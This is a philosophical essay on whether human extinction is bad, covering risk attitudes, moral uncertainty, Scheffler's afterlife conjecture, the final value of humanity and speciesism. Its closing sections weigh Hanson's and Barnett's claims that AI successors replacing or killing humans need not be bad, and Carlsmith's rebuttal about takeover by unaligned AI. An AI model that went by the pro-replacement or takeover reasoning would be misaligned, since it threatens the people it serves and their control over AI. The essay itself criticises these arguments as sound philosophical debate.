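In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute three points in the argument. The first is that we should adopt the risk attitudes of the people we affect. Pettigrew supports this with the case of a hiker leading a roped party in bad weather. The leader can't consult the others, but knows that a few of them would rather turn back than risk serious harm for a view. Most people think the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation, that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also fits other cases better. For example, it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though a cautious friend might prefer the money.

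However, their explanation doesn't fully help Ana. Future people can't consent to being born into a world that may turn out miserable, so a duty to avoid unconsented harm could also count against creating them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty explains people's intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that the duty exists.

Next they argue that Pettigrew's principle breaks down for future people, because what we do affects who they are and how they feel about risk. Suppose you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your settled thirties. The first is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. The second is sure to be fairly satisfied, and will grow up to love risk. The first child would have preferred the safe option and the second would have preferred the gamble, so the principle implies that whichever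 you choose, you should have chosen the other. This is a serious problem for adopting the attitudes of people who don't exist yet, but it doesn't affect someone who is cautious on their own account.

The third reply applies to cautious people too. Even if avoiding a miserable future is all that matters, ending humanity may be a poor way to do it. We could work against the things that would make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarian rule. In the toy case, suppose we can lower the chance of the bad future from 20% to 10%. If the 10 points go to the good future, survival is worth

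−200 + 0.9² × 300 = +43

to the person who squares probabilities. If they go to extinction instead, the gamble is worth

−200 + 0.9² × 200 + 0.8² × 100 = +26.

Moving probability from misery to happiness is always better than moving the same amount from misery to extinction, whatever someone's attitude to risk. The comparison assumes both shifts are equally easy, and a believer in Pettigrew's argument could say that tyranny may keep coming back while extinction is permanent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that peaceful extinction isn't easy either. Even the founder of a movement for voluntary extinction admits that it would take everyone's cooperation and no accidents. A violent attempt might fail and leave behind the misery it was meant to prevent.

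Mogensen adds that the consequences of extinction are also uncertain. Animals would remain, and another civilisation or a badly designed AI might replace us. A cautious person should also consider the whole universe, and nobody knows how much happiness or misery it contains elsewhere. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rest of the universe is worth 0, a 20% chance that it is worth −1,000 and a 20% chance that it is worth +1,000. If we add these values to each outcome in the toy case and square the probabilities as before, extinction is worth −320 and survival about −301. Survival is now slightly better than extinction instead of slightly worse, although humanity's prospects are the same.

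This happens because, with so much background uncertainty, extinction no longer guarantees a particular outcome. In Mogensen's illustration, based on Pettigrew's figures, survival remains preferable even for someone who raises probabilities to the 21st power. The reply is powerful if we accept that a decision about humanity should depend on the happiness of unknown aliens. Someone who finds that absurd may conclude that the theory of risk is wrong, but rejecting it also removes Pettigrew's reason for preferring extinction.

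### What someone unsure should do

Ben may not be certain of his principle. A common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by multiplying the value each moral view assigns to an outcome by our confidence in that view and adding the results. Under this proposal, if Ben is 60% confident in his person-affecting view and 40% in the total view, he should give each later life a weight of 0.4. He would then weigh extinction as Ana does, even though he still thinks his own view is more likely to be true.

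If the future is larger, he needs much less confidence in the total view. With 100 trillion good lives at stake, less than 0.1% is enough for him to fund pandemic defence instead of arms control. It seems wrong for a view he considers almost certainly false to settle the matter. The same method could also lead him to the opposite conclusion if he has a little confidence in a pessimistic view. If he is 1% confident that those 100 trillion lives would be good and count fully, but 2% confident that they would be equally bad and count fully, he should prefer the childless ending.

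Mogensen warns that moral uncertainty tends to favour the pessimists slightly. Some plausible views put the critical level at zero and others put it higher, but hardly any put it below zero, so the average is above zero. If Ben is equally confident in the total view and in a view with a critical level of 30, he should act roughly as if the level were 15. He would still value good lives, but less than he would under the total view.

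Comparing amounts of value between moral views is also difficult. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose putting the views on a common scale so that each has equal influence. If we scale them using only the options Ben has, and he has just two, the stakes can't be higher on one view than on another, however many lives it counts. Ben should then follow the view he thinks more likely and fund arms control. So whether moral uncertainty obliges him to worry about extinction depends on a technical choice about scaling that facts about the future can't settle.

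A different reason to avoid extinction is that it can't be undone. If humanity survives and the future looks likely to be bad, later people can still decide not to have children, or not to settle other planets. They may know more than we do, and have had longer to think about ethics. The ability to choose later has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

In the toy case, suppose later people would recognise a quarter of the bad futures in time and bring them peacefully to an end. The chance of −200 falls from 20% to 15%, and the other 5% goes to 0. For someone who squares probabilities, survival is now worth

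−200 + 0.85² × 200 + 0.8² × 100 = +8.5.

Before, it was worth −8, so the option is enough to change this cautious person's mind.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop later has real but fairly small value, because it is least likely to be used where we most need it. Later people would have to understand that their future was bad, care about that, and coordinate well enough to stop. Societies like that would probably not create a terrible future in the first place. A tyrant, or an AI indifferent to suffering, wouldn't give up power because we had hoped it would. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future was likely to fall between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option added only 0.07.

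If Ben has no idea whether the future will be good or bad, but thinks later people are at least somewhat more likely than we are to judge this correctly and act on it, he has a reason, possibly a strong one, to avoid extinction now without first deciding that extinction is bad. He loses that reason if he expects cruel or indifferent rulers to take control before anyone can decide, or if he thinks no later benefit could justify the agony that people and animals would go through in the meantime.

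## Whether humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

Temkin's refusal of immortality in a world without children suggests that some people care about something other than the number of good lives. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them, and Ana has to explain why that matters so much.

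### An asteroid and an infertile world

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for an explanation in the lives of people who already exist. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks each of us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. (By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death, not a religious afterlife.)

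He predicts that few people would be indifferent to this just because they won't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also predicts that few would decide whether to mind by weighing the joys and friendships the asteroid prevents against the torture and oppression it prevents. He infers that we want more than the best consequences. He thinks our dismay would come from losing the people and things we value, because there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing something and wanting it to last. He claims only that he and many others would react like this, not that everyone would.

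To set aside grief for particular people, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. As in the childless ending, nobody has to die early, but here people haven't chosen to be childless. James imagines her characters losing interest in almost everything, including sex. Scheffler doesn't rely on all her details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

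Some activities would suffer if people knew humanity would soon die out. A cure for cancer may take decades to find, and its value lies mostly in helping people afterwards. Writers and composers want an audience, and people who keep up a tradition want someone to hand it on to. Scheffler speculates that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose some of its appeal, because our idea of a good life may depend on having a place in a chain of generations. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever, and friendship to keep much of its importance. Games might also keep their appeal, since goals like putting a hotel on a Monopoly board never had a purpose outside the game.

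He also uses the infertile world to question how selfish people are. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as an emergency. In the infertile world the same people would die at the same ages, but nobody would come after them. If people would find that catastrophic, he argues, then in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

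Disappointment might explain part of this, because the people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas we have always known that we would die. Scheffler thinks people who had always known they would be the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. The young might fear having nobody to look after them in old age, but he thinks they would still see the infertility as a catastrophe even if robots could look after them. Both replies are guesses about how people would feel. His conclusion about selfishness also goes too far, because what depresses people isn't always what they would sacrifice most to prevent. For example, someone who despaired in the infertile world might still refuse to die tonight to end the infertility.

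### Whether extinction is the loss, or only expecting it

Scheffler's conjecture concerns people who know that the end is coming. Ana's figure doesn't account for such knowledge, because she imagined both disasters striking without warning. Ben can therefore accept the conjecture and count the last generation's despair among the harms of extinction. Successors help Ana's case only if they affect what our activities are *worth*, not just how we feel about them.

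Scheffler distinguishes three theses. His attitudinal thesis is that many things would matter less to us if we lost confidence that others will live after us. His evaluative thesis is that the value of those things depends on whether others actually will live after us. His justificatory thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to those things only if others will live after us.

The infertile world directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. To argue that we also accept the other two, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to cure our despair, either by making humanity continue or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe it will. He thinks we wouldn't regard these two cures as equally good, because the drug would leave us mistaken about what our activities are worth.

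People could refuse the drug for other reasons, such as a dislike of deception. We can avoid this problem by supposing that the last people on Earth live contentedly because they believe a distant colony will carry on after them. The colony has failed, but they never find out. Any years they spent developing a vaccine for the colonists were wasted, but the string quartets they played to each other seem to have been worth as much as if the colony had survived. Scheffler similarly finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its full value if humanity were about to end, but he is less certain about intellectual work, such as a historian's research on Bulgarian military history.

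So some value does depend on successors, but probably not enough to account for Ana's preference. Suppose a life that loses all its value counts as one death. If extinction took all the value from the lives of the eight billion people now alive, this would add eight billion deaths, but her extra weight is 31.6 billion. To make up the difference, extinction would also have to take away about a quarter of the value of the roughly 100 billion lives that have already ended. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield doubts that the harm reaches back so far. He thinks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's.

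The argument from successors might also prove too much. If our activities are worthwhile only if our successors' are, then the last generation's activities are worthless, which makes the previous generation's worthless too, and so on back to us. Since humanity will end some day, nothing would matter now. Handfield thinks Scheffler hints at a requirement this extreme in some of his comments, and prefers a milder one, that others carry on our projects for a substantial but finite time. On the milder version, extinction in the year 5000 might take nothing away from Ana's own work, so her concern about extinction then needs another source.

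### Unfinished projects

Ana might appeal instead to projects that belong to humanity as a whole, as Bennett does when he says that extinction would leave important business unfinished. But this argument works only for some projects. Curing cancer is worthwhile because people get cancer, so if humanity went extinct, the lack of a cure would not be a further loss. Never finding a complete theory of the universe would be a further loss if knowing it is good in itself.

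Handfield considers several things people might mean by saying that progress is good. Progress can improve later lives, but that is a point about welfare. If a longer period of progress were better in itself, it would be better to discover the same chemical elements more slowly. More plausibly, what matters is the highest level humanity ever reaches, and a longer future gives it more time to improve. Handfield doubts even this, though he says he can't refute it.

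Caring about the highest achievement also gives no reason to continue once humanity can't do any better. Handfield quotes Thomas Hurka, who says many of us think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights. If Ana views human history the same way, she should welcome a painless extinction before the decline. If she would still regret that extinction, she cares about more than humanity's highest achievement.

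According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people made grave sacrifices for future generations, and that those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. But many sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. If soldiers died to free their country and succeeded, extinction in 2100 wouldn't undo the decades of freedom that followed. The argument works better for sacrifices whose benefits haven't arrived yet, such as giving up flying to protect the climate of the next century. These sacrifices give us some reason to keep humanity going, but hardly one as strong as the reason to prevent billions of deaths.

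### Preserving humanity without multiplying people

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), bases concern for the future on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value, rather than on a duty to promote the good. In a review, Greaves lists the four kinds of reasons he gives: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reasons of interest are those from the infertile world discussed earlier, where our own activities lose value without successors. Someone who loves humanity may want it to continue even if its survival does nothing for her own projects.

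*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, and the other is to respond properly to humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. Frick argues that humanity has this kind of value, as do natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and that an appropriate response to it includes being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. If he is right, everyone has reason to value humanity for its own sake, even a visitor from another planet, whether or not they already do.

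Someone who loves a cathedral wants it to stay standing, but needn't want a hundred copies. Likewise, humanity's final value gives us reason to preserve humanity, but not to make its population as large as possible. Ana can therefore agree with Narveson that we have no reason to create happy people merely to have more of them, and still mind extinction. She also avoids the repugnant conclusion, unless she separately adopts the total view. Frick's reason for preserving humanity can be overridden if future lives would be very bad, and he wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive.

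We value some things for their own sake without trying to preserve them, such as a firework or a joke, which are supposed to end. Frick's argument therefore works only if humanity is more like a cathedral than a firework. Handfield doubts that a species is better for lasting longer. He compares a population the size of New York's that dies out early with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. The two histories contain equally good lives, matched one to one, and he sees no reason to prefer either. The people Coleman and colleagues asked about a similar pair preferred the longer future. Frick's supporters can share that preference, since humanity will eventually end and delaying extinction is the only way to preserve it.

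Handfield also finds it very hard to believe that we should let someone suffer a painful kick in the shins so that the contents of the Uffizi Gallery can outlast humanity for a while. But paintings are for looking at, and nobody would be left to look at them. Humanity doesn't need outside observers, because its own members can enjoy what it contains.

### How much is the additional value worth?

Fanciullo calls positions like Frick's "additional value views", on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. He compares them with the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of survival is the total welfare of future lives. He finds additional value views more attractive at first, but thinks they face problems when future lives are bad.

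Suppose 80 billion people will live if humanity survives. Some of their lives will be barely worth living, with a welfare of +1, and the rest barely not worth living, with a welfare of −1. If *k* billion lives are bad, total welfare in billions is 80 − 2*k*, so on the welfare aggregation view survival is better than extinction as long as fewer than 40 billion lives are bad. Now give humanity an additional value of 20 billion. The total becomes

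100 − 2*k*,

and survival is better as long as fewer than 50 billion lives are bad. Fanciullo's objection is that nobody can justify one stopping point over another. Why 50 billion, and not 45 or 60?

Someone who thinks humanity has additional value beyond its total welfare could say that this value disappears once total welfare becomes negative. Fanciullo replies that the additional value would then amount to almost nothing, because it could decide the case against extinction only when total welfare was exactly zero.

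The supporter might instead call survival and extinction "imprecisely equal" for part of the range. Einstein and Bach may be imprecisely equal as geniuses, since neither seems greater and one more paper from Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. But if 80 billion bad lives would be worse than extinction, the imprecise equality must stop somewhere before that, and where it stops also seems arbitrary.

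Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, because humanity might have a definite value that we can't work out. He still prefers the welfare aggregation view, whose answers are straightforward. But they are straightforward only because the example says how good or bad each life is. In practice, someone would have to decide how much happiness makes up for a week of agony, and nobody has a principled formula for that either. Simplicity is also a weak reason to ignore a value, since it would be simpler still to count only how long people live and ignore how happy they are.

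His objection to a value that depends on welfare also doesn't apply to choices between risks. Suppose Ana thinks losing humanity's final value would be as bad as 15.8 billion deaths, provided that total welfare isn't negative. Everyone agrees that survival is better than extinction if the future will be good, but the size of this value still affects how much we should give up to survive. If Ana counted only deaths, she would remove a 2% chance of the 99% disaster before a 1% chance of extinction. If she added the equivalent of 15.8 billion deaths to the toll of extinction, she would remove the extinction risk first.

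Such a condition is strange because humanity could suddenly lose 15.8 billion deaths' worth of value if a single life went from barely worth living to not quite worth living. Ana could avoid this by letting humanity's value shrink gradually as people's lives get worse.

### When it would be better for humanity to end

Handfield argues that our most important reasons to prolong the species are partial, because they come from our relationship to the people who will carry on our projects. He uses a simple model in which a generation has private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets from later generations continuing its projects. If *n* generations ever live, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

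wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where *p* stands for private goods and *s* for shared goods. Either can be negative. Our descendants could reduce our wellbeing by committing terrible injustices, for example.

Suppose our generation has a wellbeing of 50 from private goods and would gain another 10 if a further generation carried on its work. Conditions have become so bad that the new generation's private goods would give it only −30. Having children would raise our wellbeing to 60, but it would create a generation whose members would be better off never having lived. That generation could then raise its own wellbeing from −30 to −20 by having children who are just as badly off. If there are five such generations before people stop having children, and we simply add up everyone's wellbeing, the total is 100 lower than if our generation had been the last. Yet every generation that had children benefited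 from doing so. This is the tragic conflict Handfield has in mind, and he thinks that if creating such people harms them, it may be wrong to continue at all.

He thinks a conflict like this will almost certainly arise if humanity lasts long enough. The Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years, and moving to another star only delays the problem. He warns that the people who have to decide may be slow to recognise that it is time to stop, because they will be thinking of their own projects.

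The conflict gives us no reason to welcome extinction now. A few generations with terrible lives could still be followed by many with good ones, so there is an impartial case for ending humanity only if *all* later generations would probably have wretched lives. Nothing we know about this century suggests that they would. Ana can give great weight to avoiding extinction today and still agree that people on a dying planet should stop having children.

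Handfield calls these reasons partial for convenience, but admits that any benevolent outsider would also want our projects to flourish. However, some generation has to be the last. If being last makes a generation worse off by the same amount whenever it happens, postponing extinction only changes who bears the loss. This supports Lenman's claim that the date of extinction matters only from a personal point of view, unless the additional generations would have good lives.

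### What a partial reason can justify

A reason based on personal attachment can justify a strong preference. We would think something was missing in a father who cared no more about his daughter's death than about a stranger's. Ana's attachment to humanity can likewise justify her preference if humanity is worth loving. But if that attachment is her only reason, Ben isn't wrong not to share it. To say that he is missing something, she needs to show that humanity deserves this concern, as Frick argues it does.

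Acting out of partiality is harder to justify when other people are worse off as a result. A father may spend money on his daughter's education that could have saved strangers, but hardly anyone thinks he may let a hundred strangers drown to save her. When Ana imagined herself as a visitor, she gave up one of the four units of extra weight she had given extinction, each worth 7.92 billion deaths. Without that unit, she would treat a 1% chance of extinction as equal to a 4% chance of the 99% disaster. So if she can remove either a 1% extinction risk or a 4.5% disaster risk, her attachment leads her to remove the extinction risk and accept about 276 million more expected deaths (356 million less 80 million).

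Ana can reply that the people at risk are human too. If they all shared her attachment, they might accept the danger together, as a family may accept hardship to keep its farm. But in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, more than a fifth of people said extinction would be neither good nor bad. Ana would be imposing the risk on them for something they don't value. She can hope strongly for humanity's survival, but she should leave this unit out when she advises a government.

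### Ana's four units

The visitor test divided Ana's extra weight into parts, and each part needs a different defence.

| Part of Ana's extra weight | What could support it | What she has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| One unit that she gives only as a human | Love of humanity, or projects that need successors | Her tie to humanity gives her a reason that a visitor may lack |
| Two units that depend on humanity already existing | Humanity's final value | Humanity deserves to last, and its lasting is worth about 15.8 billion deaths |
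| One unit that she would also give to starting humanity | The welfare of later people | Their lives would be good, and it is better if such lives exist |

The unit she gives only as a human may be the same quarter of her extra weight that disappeared when she moved both disasters to the year 5000. If so, it comes from the projects and traditions of her own time. Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters more than biology, so these don't obviously require *human* successors. Scheffler suspects that a new species of non-human persons would give us some consolation, but doubts it would seem as good to us as human survival, partly because we would feel less connected to their future.

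The two units for existing humanity require the strongest belief, because 15.8 billion deaths is nearly twice the world's population. People rarely value anything else so highly for its own sake. If Ana thought that losing each of the world's about 7,000 living languages was as bad as a thousand deaths, losing them all would be as bad as seven million deaths, less than a two-thousandth of 15.8 billion. She could say that humanity is more than a collection of languages and artworks, because it includes everyone who can create or care about them. But she would have to believe that this makes humanity worth vastly more than everything she can list, and Frick's comparison with artworks and natural wonders doesn't establish that.

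Ana can check whether final value is her reason by imagining a smaller future population. Suppose that after this century there will be one billion lives per century instead of ten billion, with each life just as good and humanity lasting just as long. The final value of humanity's survival should stay the same, while the value of later people's welfare should fall by nine-tenths. Her four units, three for final value and one for welfare, then become 3.1, so she should treat a 1% chance of extinction as equal to about a 4.1% chance of the 99% disaster, not 5%. If she says 1.4% instead, all four units were for later people's welfare, and she should defend her preference on that ground.

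## Whether preferring humans to machine successors is prejudice

Ana gives one of her four units to the welfare of later people, and happy machines could supply that welfare instead. Ben says that if the machines would be happier than people, any preference she still has for humans is favouritism.

*[Thought Experiment] If Human Extinction “Improves the World,” Should We Oppose It?*, an online forum post by a utilitarian, accuses other utilitarians of prejudice. It supposes that humans die out and a superintelligence then enjoys far more well-being than humans ever could. It argues that utilitarians shouldn't care who has the happiness, so those who still want humans to survive must have a "species bias". The post also appeals to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a world without knowing who they will be in it. It argues that if we didn't know whether we would be human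 or machine, we would choose the world with more total happiness.

The veil doesn't quite support that. Suppose one world has ten billion humans with a lifetime welfare of 50 each, and another has 100 billion machines with 10 each. The machines' total is twice as large, but anyone sure of being born in whichever world they chose would pick the human world. The argument works better if each machine is happier than each human, as the post supposes. Even then, the chooser might be one of the people who died to make room for the machines.

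One respondent to the post agreed that the charge of prejudice applies to hedonic utilitarians, who count only pleasure and pain, but not to person-affecting preference utilitarians. The respondent said that, on the latter view, we may prefer our descendants to be human because those descendants don't exist yet. Another respondent denied that objective value exists and said that altruists have to choose what to maximise. This defence is too broad, because someone who chose to maximise only white people's happiness could also use it.

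The first reply applies Ben's own principle to machines. If nobody loses anything by never existing, machines that we never build lose nothing, and Ana treats nobody unfairly by preferring not to build them. To call her unfair, Ben would have to say that possible machines lose something by never existing, and then he would have to say the same of possible humans.

The general argument that favoring humans is prejudice comes from the debate about animals. Speciesism typically means putting the interests of one's own species ahead of those of others, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism*. Peter Singer argues that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the sufferer's species. The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* lay out the argument that special concern for humans is a prejudice like racism, because a preference without a reason is a prejudice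 and "it's a human" is no more a reason than "he's white".

This is a powerful objection to ignoring a conscious machine in agony. But Ana can want humans to continue without ignoring anyone's pain, just as a Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking English speakers matter less.

### Whether "it's a human being" can be a reason

Bernard Williams defended special concern for humans in a lecture and essay called "The Human Prejudice". According to the University of Oregon's announcement of the lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, he traces the charge of prejudice to "a deep misconception" that projects human attitudes onto the universe. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains Williams's view that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it, and humans simply matter more *to us*. Critics say that sentience or rationality should matter instead, and Williams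 asks why. If they answer that we care about those traits, he replies that we also care about being human. If they answer that those traits are simply better, he suspects them of imagining that the universe favors those traits.

This puts the two sides on the same footing, but it doesn't show that Ana is right. Ben can value happiness and not humanity without making a mistake that Williams could point to. Judging from a human point of view also doesn't commit anyone to favouring humans, just as a male judge doesn't have to favour men.

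Williams saw that favouring humans resembles racism, but pointed out a difference in how the two attitudes work. Racists usually either discriminate without giving a reason or make up false ones, such as claims about intelligence. People who favour humans do so openly, for instance when they defend human rights, and rarely look for a further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, because racists could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that he admitted the difference might not clear humans of prejudice. That concedes the important point, since racism would still be prejudice if racists openly treated race as a basic reason.

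Someone who wanted all future people to be white would seem racist even if they wished no harm to anyone, so Ana can't distinguish her preference from racism just by saying that hers harms nobody. The better answer is that skin colour makes almost no difference to what a life contains, while a machine might have no body, childhood, parents or old age. This answer becomes weaker the more the machines' lives resemble ours, because her preference would then look more like a preference about skin colour.

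Savulescu argues for this with a thought experiment in which we discover that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that we would still count them as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. This answers the objection to Williams, but it is a problem for Ana, who defined humanity as *Homo sapiens*. If she wouldn't mind her silicon neighbours inheriting the Earth, biology isn't what matters to her, and she might also accept machines that shared our way of life. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, defends Williams against transhumanists who think species membership is irrelevant. The thought experiment suggests that the transhumanists are right, at least about the biological species.

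Savulescu also argues that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we want, and that Williams's view can't account for such reasons. Grau replies that Williams allowed for reasons we could reach by reflecting on what we already care about. He adds that if some reasons don't depend on our desires, humans might have such a reason to care about humanity. Savulescu's point therefore doesn't show whether Ana or Ben is right.

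Williams's attack on impartiality is less convincing. Some philosophers define what is right by what an ideal observer would want after taking in everyone's experiences equally. Williams thought such an observer would suffer "an unendurable nightmare" and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that the observer would take in the happiness as well. Grau answers that anyone who felt all that agony would find little consolation in the happiness. He may be right, but an observer overwhelmed by horror isn't obviously a good judge of whether other people's lives are worth living.

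### Aliens who want the planet

Williams ended with a scenario in which aliens wiser and better than us conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He thought critics of the human prejudice might have to collaborate with them. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) discusses whether advanced aliens might experiment on us and predicts that a moral civilisation would leave us alone. It raises Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", only for the remote possibility that the aliens are malevolent.

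Grau quotes Singer's answer that he is "on the side that does what is right". Singer calls loyalty to the species a tribal instinct, though he thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find no alternative to removing humans. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance. Grau objects that Williams was instead asking whether an impartial morality could justify it.

An impartial morality that forbids murder can justify siding with humans against alien invaders. A visitor from a third planet, with no loyalty to humans, could take our side simply because the aliens were killing people, so the invasion doesn't test loyalty to the species. A better test is a version of Temkin's pill in which aliens peacefully settle the Earth afterward. Someone who refuses the pill on humanity's behalf can't appeal to the wrongness of killing. Savulescu seems ready to accept something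 like this replacement, since he thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

Williams compared loyalty to one's species with loyalty to a culture that a stronger culture threatens to absorb. He admitted that such loyalties have produced lies and violence, but thought they could also give life a rich and particular character. The comparison supports Ana's wish for humanity to last, but it doesn't justify giving other minds less than they deserve, because loyalty to a culture doesn't excuse mistreating foreigners.

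### Machines as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs will be our descendants and that it is a mistake to see them as aliens. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. He says AIs that learn love, music, law and liberty from us will pass them on. Because natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange they are, he calls fighting our AI descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares people who fear AI to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth on the grounds that people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them.

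Ana doesn't have to value what natural selection favours, since what spreads genes needn't be good. Hanson's argument also fits badly with the charge of speciesism, because he asks us to favour AIs on the grounds of kinship. A strict utilitarian would care just as much about equally happy aliens with no connection to us. And even if AIs are our children, we may still stop them from killing people, as loving parents may stop a child from committing murder.

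Hanson also says that people who fear AI "other" it, meaning that they treat it as a hostile outsider because it is different. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be likelier to kill everyone and overthrow governments, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
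2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do or value such things.
3. So the greater fear is an arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith objects mainly to the second step. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill human roles, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith replies that a machine can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and that laws may stop protecting people once AIs hold most of the power. He also denies that all fear of difference is prejudice. For example, if Bob is different from his neighbours because he likes murder, they are right to fear him. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI are generally happy to care about the welfare of conscious machines and don't mind that the machines are made of silicon.

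The third step doesn't follow even if the second is true. Someone who overestimates the danger from AI may simply have misjudged the evidence, as an anxious flier misjudges the danger of flying. To establish partiality, Hanson would need to show that people still fear AI after learning that the danger is no greater.

Hanson also defends the second step by arguing that future humans may be as alien to us as AIs. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks this was mostly due to competition and chance rather than better reasoning. We are glad the Greeks didn't stop this, so perhaps we shouldn't try to control our successors' values either. Carlsmith answers that almost any being would be glad of the process that gave it its values, even one that wanted to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't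 interfered. If argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would be glad. But if reasoning had nothing to do with the change and the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations value.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that he had missed part of Hanson's point, which is that AIs won't necessarily unite against us. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned, meaning that they want what people want them to want. Without that alignment, the result might be much the same for us even if the AIs didn't unite. This dispute is about how AIs would behave, and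 calling either side prejudiced wouldn't help resolve it.

The other comment objected to the word "murder". It argued that killing a terrorist to save a million people would be fine, so AI killing everyone wouldn't necessarily be bad from the point of view of the universe. But the terrorist is about to kill people, unlike the eight billion people AI would kill, so the example supports killing in defence of others. That is very different from killing people to replace them with someone happier.

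In his later work, Hanson worries more about human culture. On his blog, he writes about "cultural drift" and warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless we find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. The Trajectory's interview with him, *Robin Hanson*, is subtitled "A Successor Must be Adaptive". Adaptiveness is a poor standard for Ben to borrow, because mosquitoes are adaptive too. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz quotes an exchange in which someone called Katja says she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, but would mind losing the underlying value of enjoying what she eats. When Hanson asks for an example of a change that worries her, she suggests AIs that *just* want to make a profit. He replies that people already want profit. They do, but most of them want to spend it on something, and a successor that wanted only profit would have lost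 the kind of underlying value that Katja wants to keep.

### Whether the case for delaying AI needs partiality

Matthew Barnett raises the charge of speciesism in the debate about slowing AI down. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that utilitarians should judge extinction by AI differently from extinction by asteroid, because an asteroid might leave an empty universe, while AIs that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation. For a utilitarian, preventing human extinction outweighs the drawbacks of delaying AI only if the AIs' civilisation would contain less welfare than ours.

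Barnett considers two reasons to think that unaligned AIs, which don't share human preferences, would produce a worse future than aligned ones. First, unaligned AIs might not be conscious. He replies that consciousness may not be very rare, since it probably evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. He adds that satisfying an odd goal can also be a conscious pleasure, and that an AI's desire for a paperclip is not obviously less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch. Second, aligned AIs might be more inclined to create happy beings. He replies that few humans want to fill the universe with happiness, and that people breed other conscious creatures mostly for food.

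He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a utilitarian, and that people who still want long delays are often "human species preservationists", who value the species beyond the people in it. He calls this speciesist and thinks that is a decent reason to reject it. He accepts that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay by arguing that the AIs would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering. But he thinks its usual supporters rely on an unstated preference for humans. (He has a separate argument, from the interests of people now alive.)

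Ana is not quite the preservationist he describes, who would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years and accept billions of early deaths to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. She treats that reduction as worth 396 million deaths, so she would refuse the delay.

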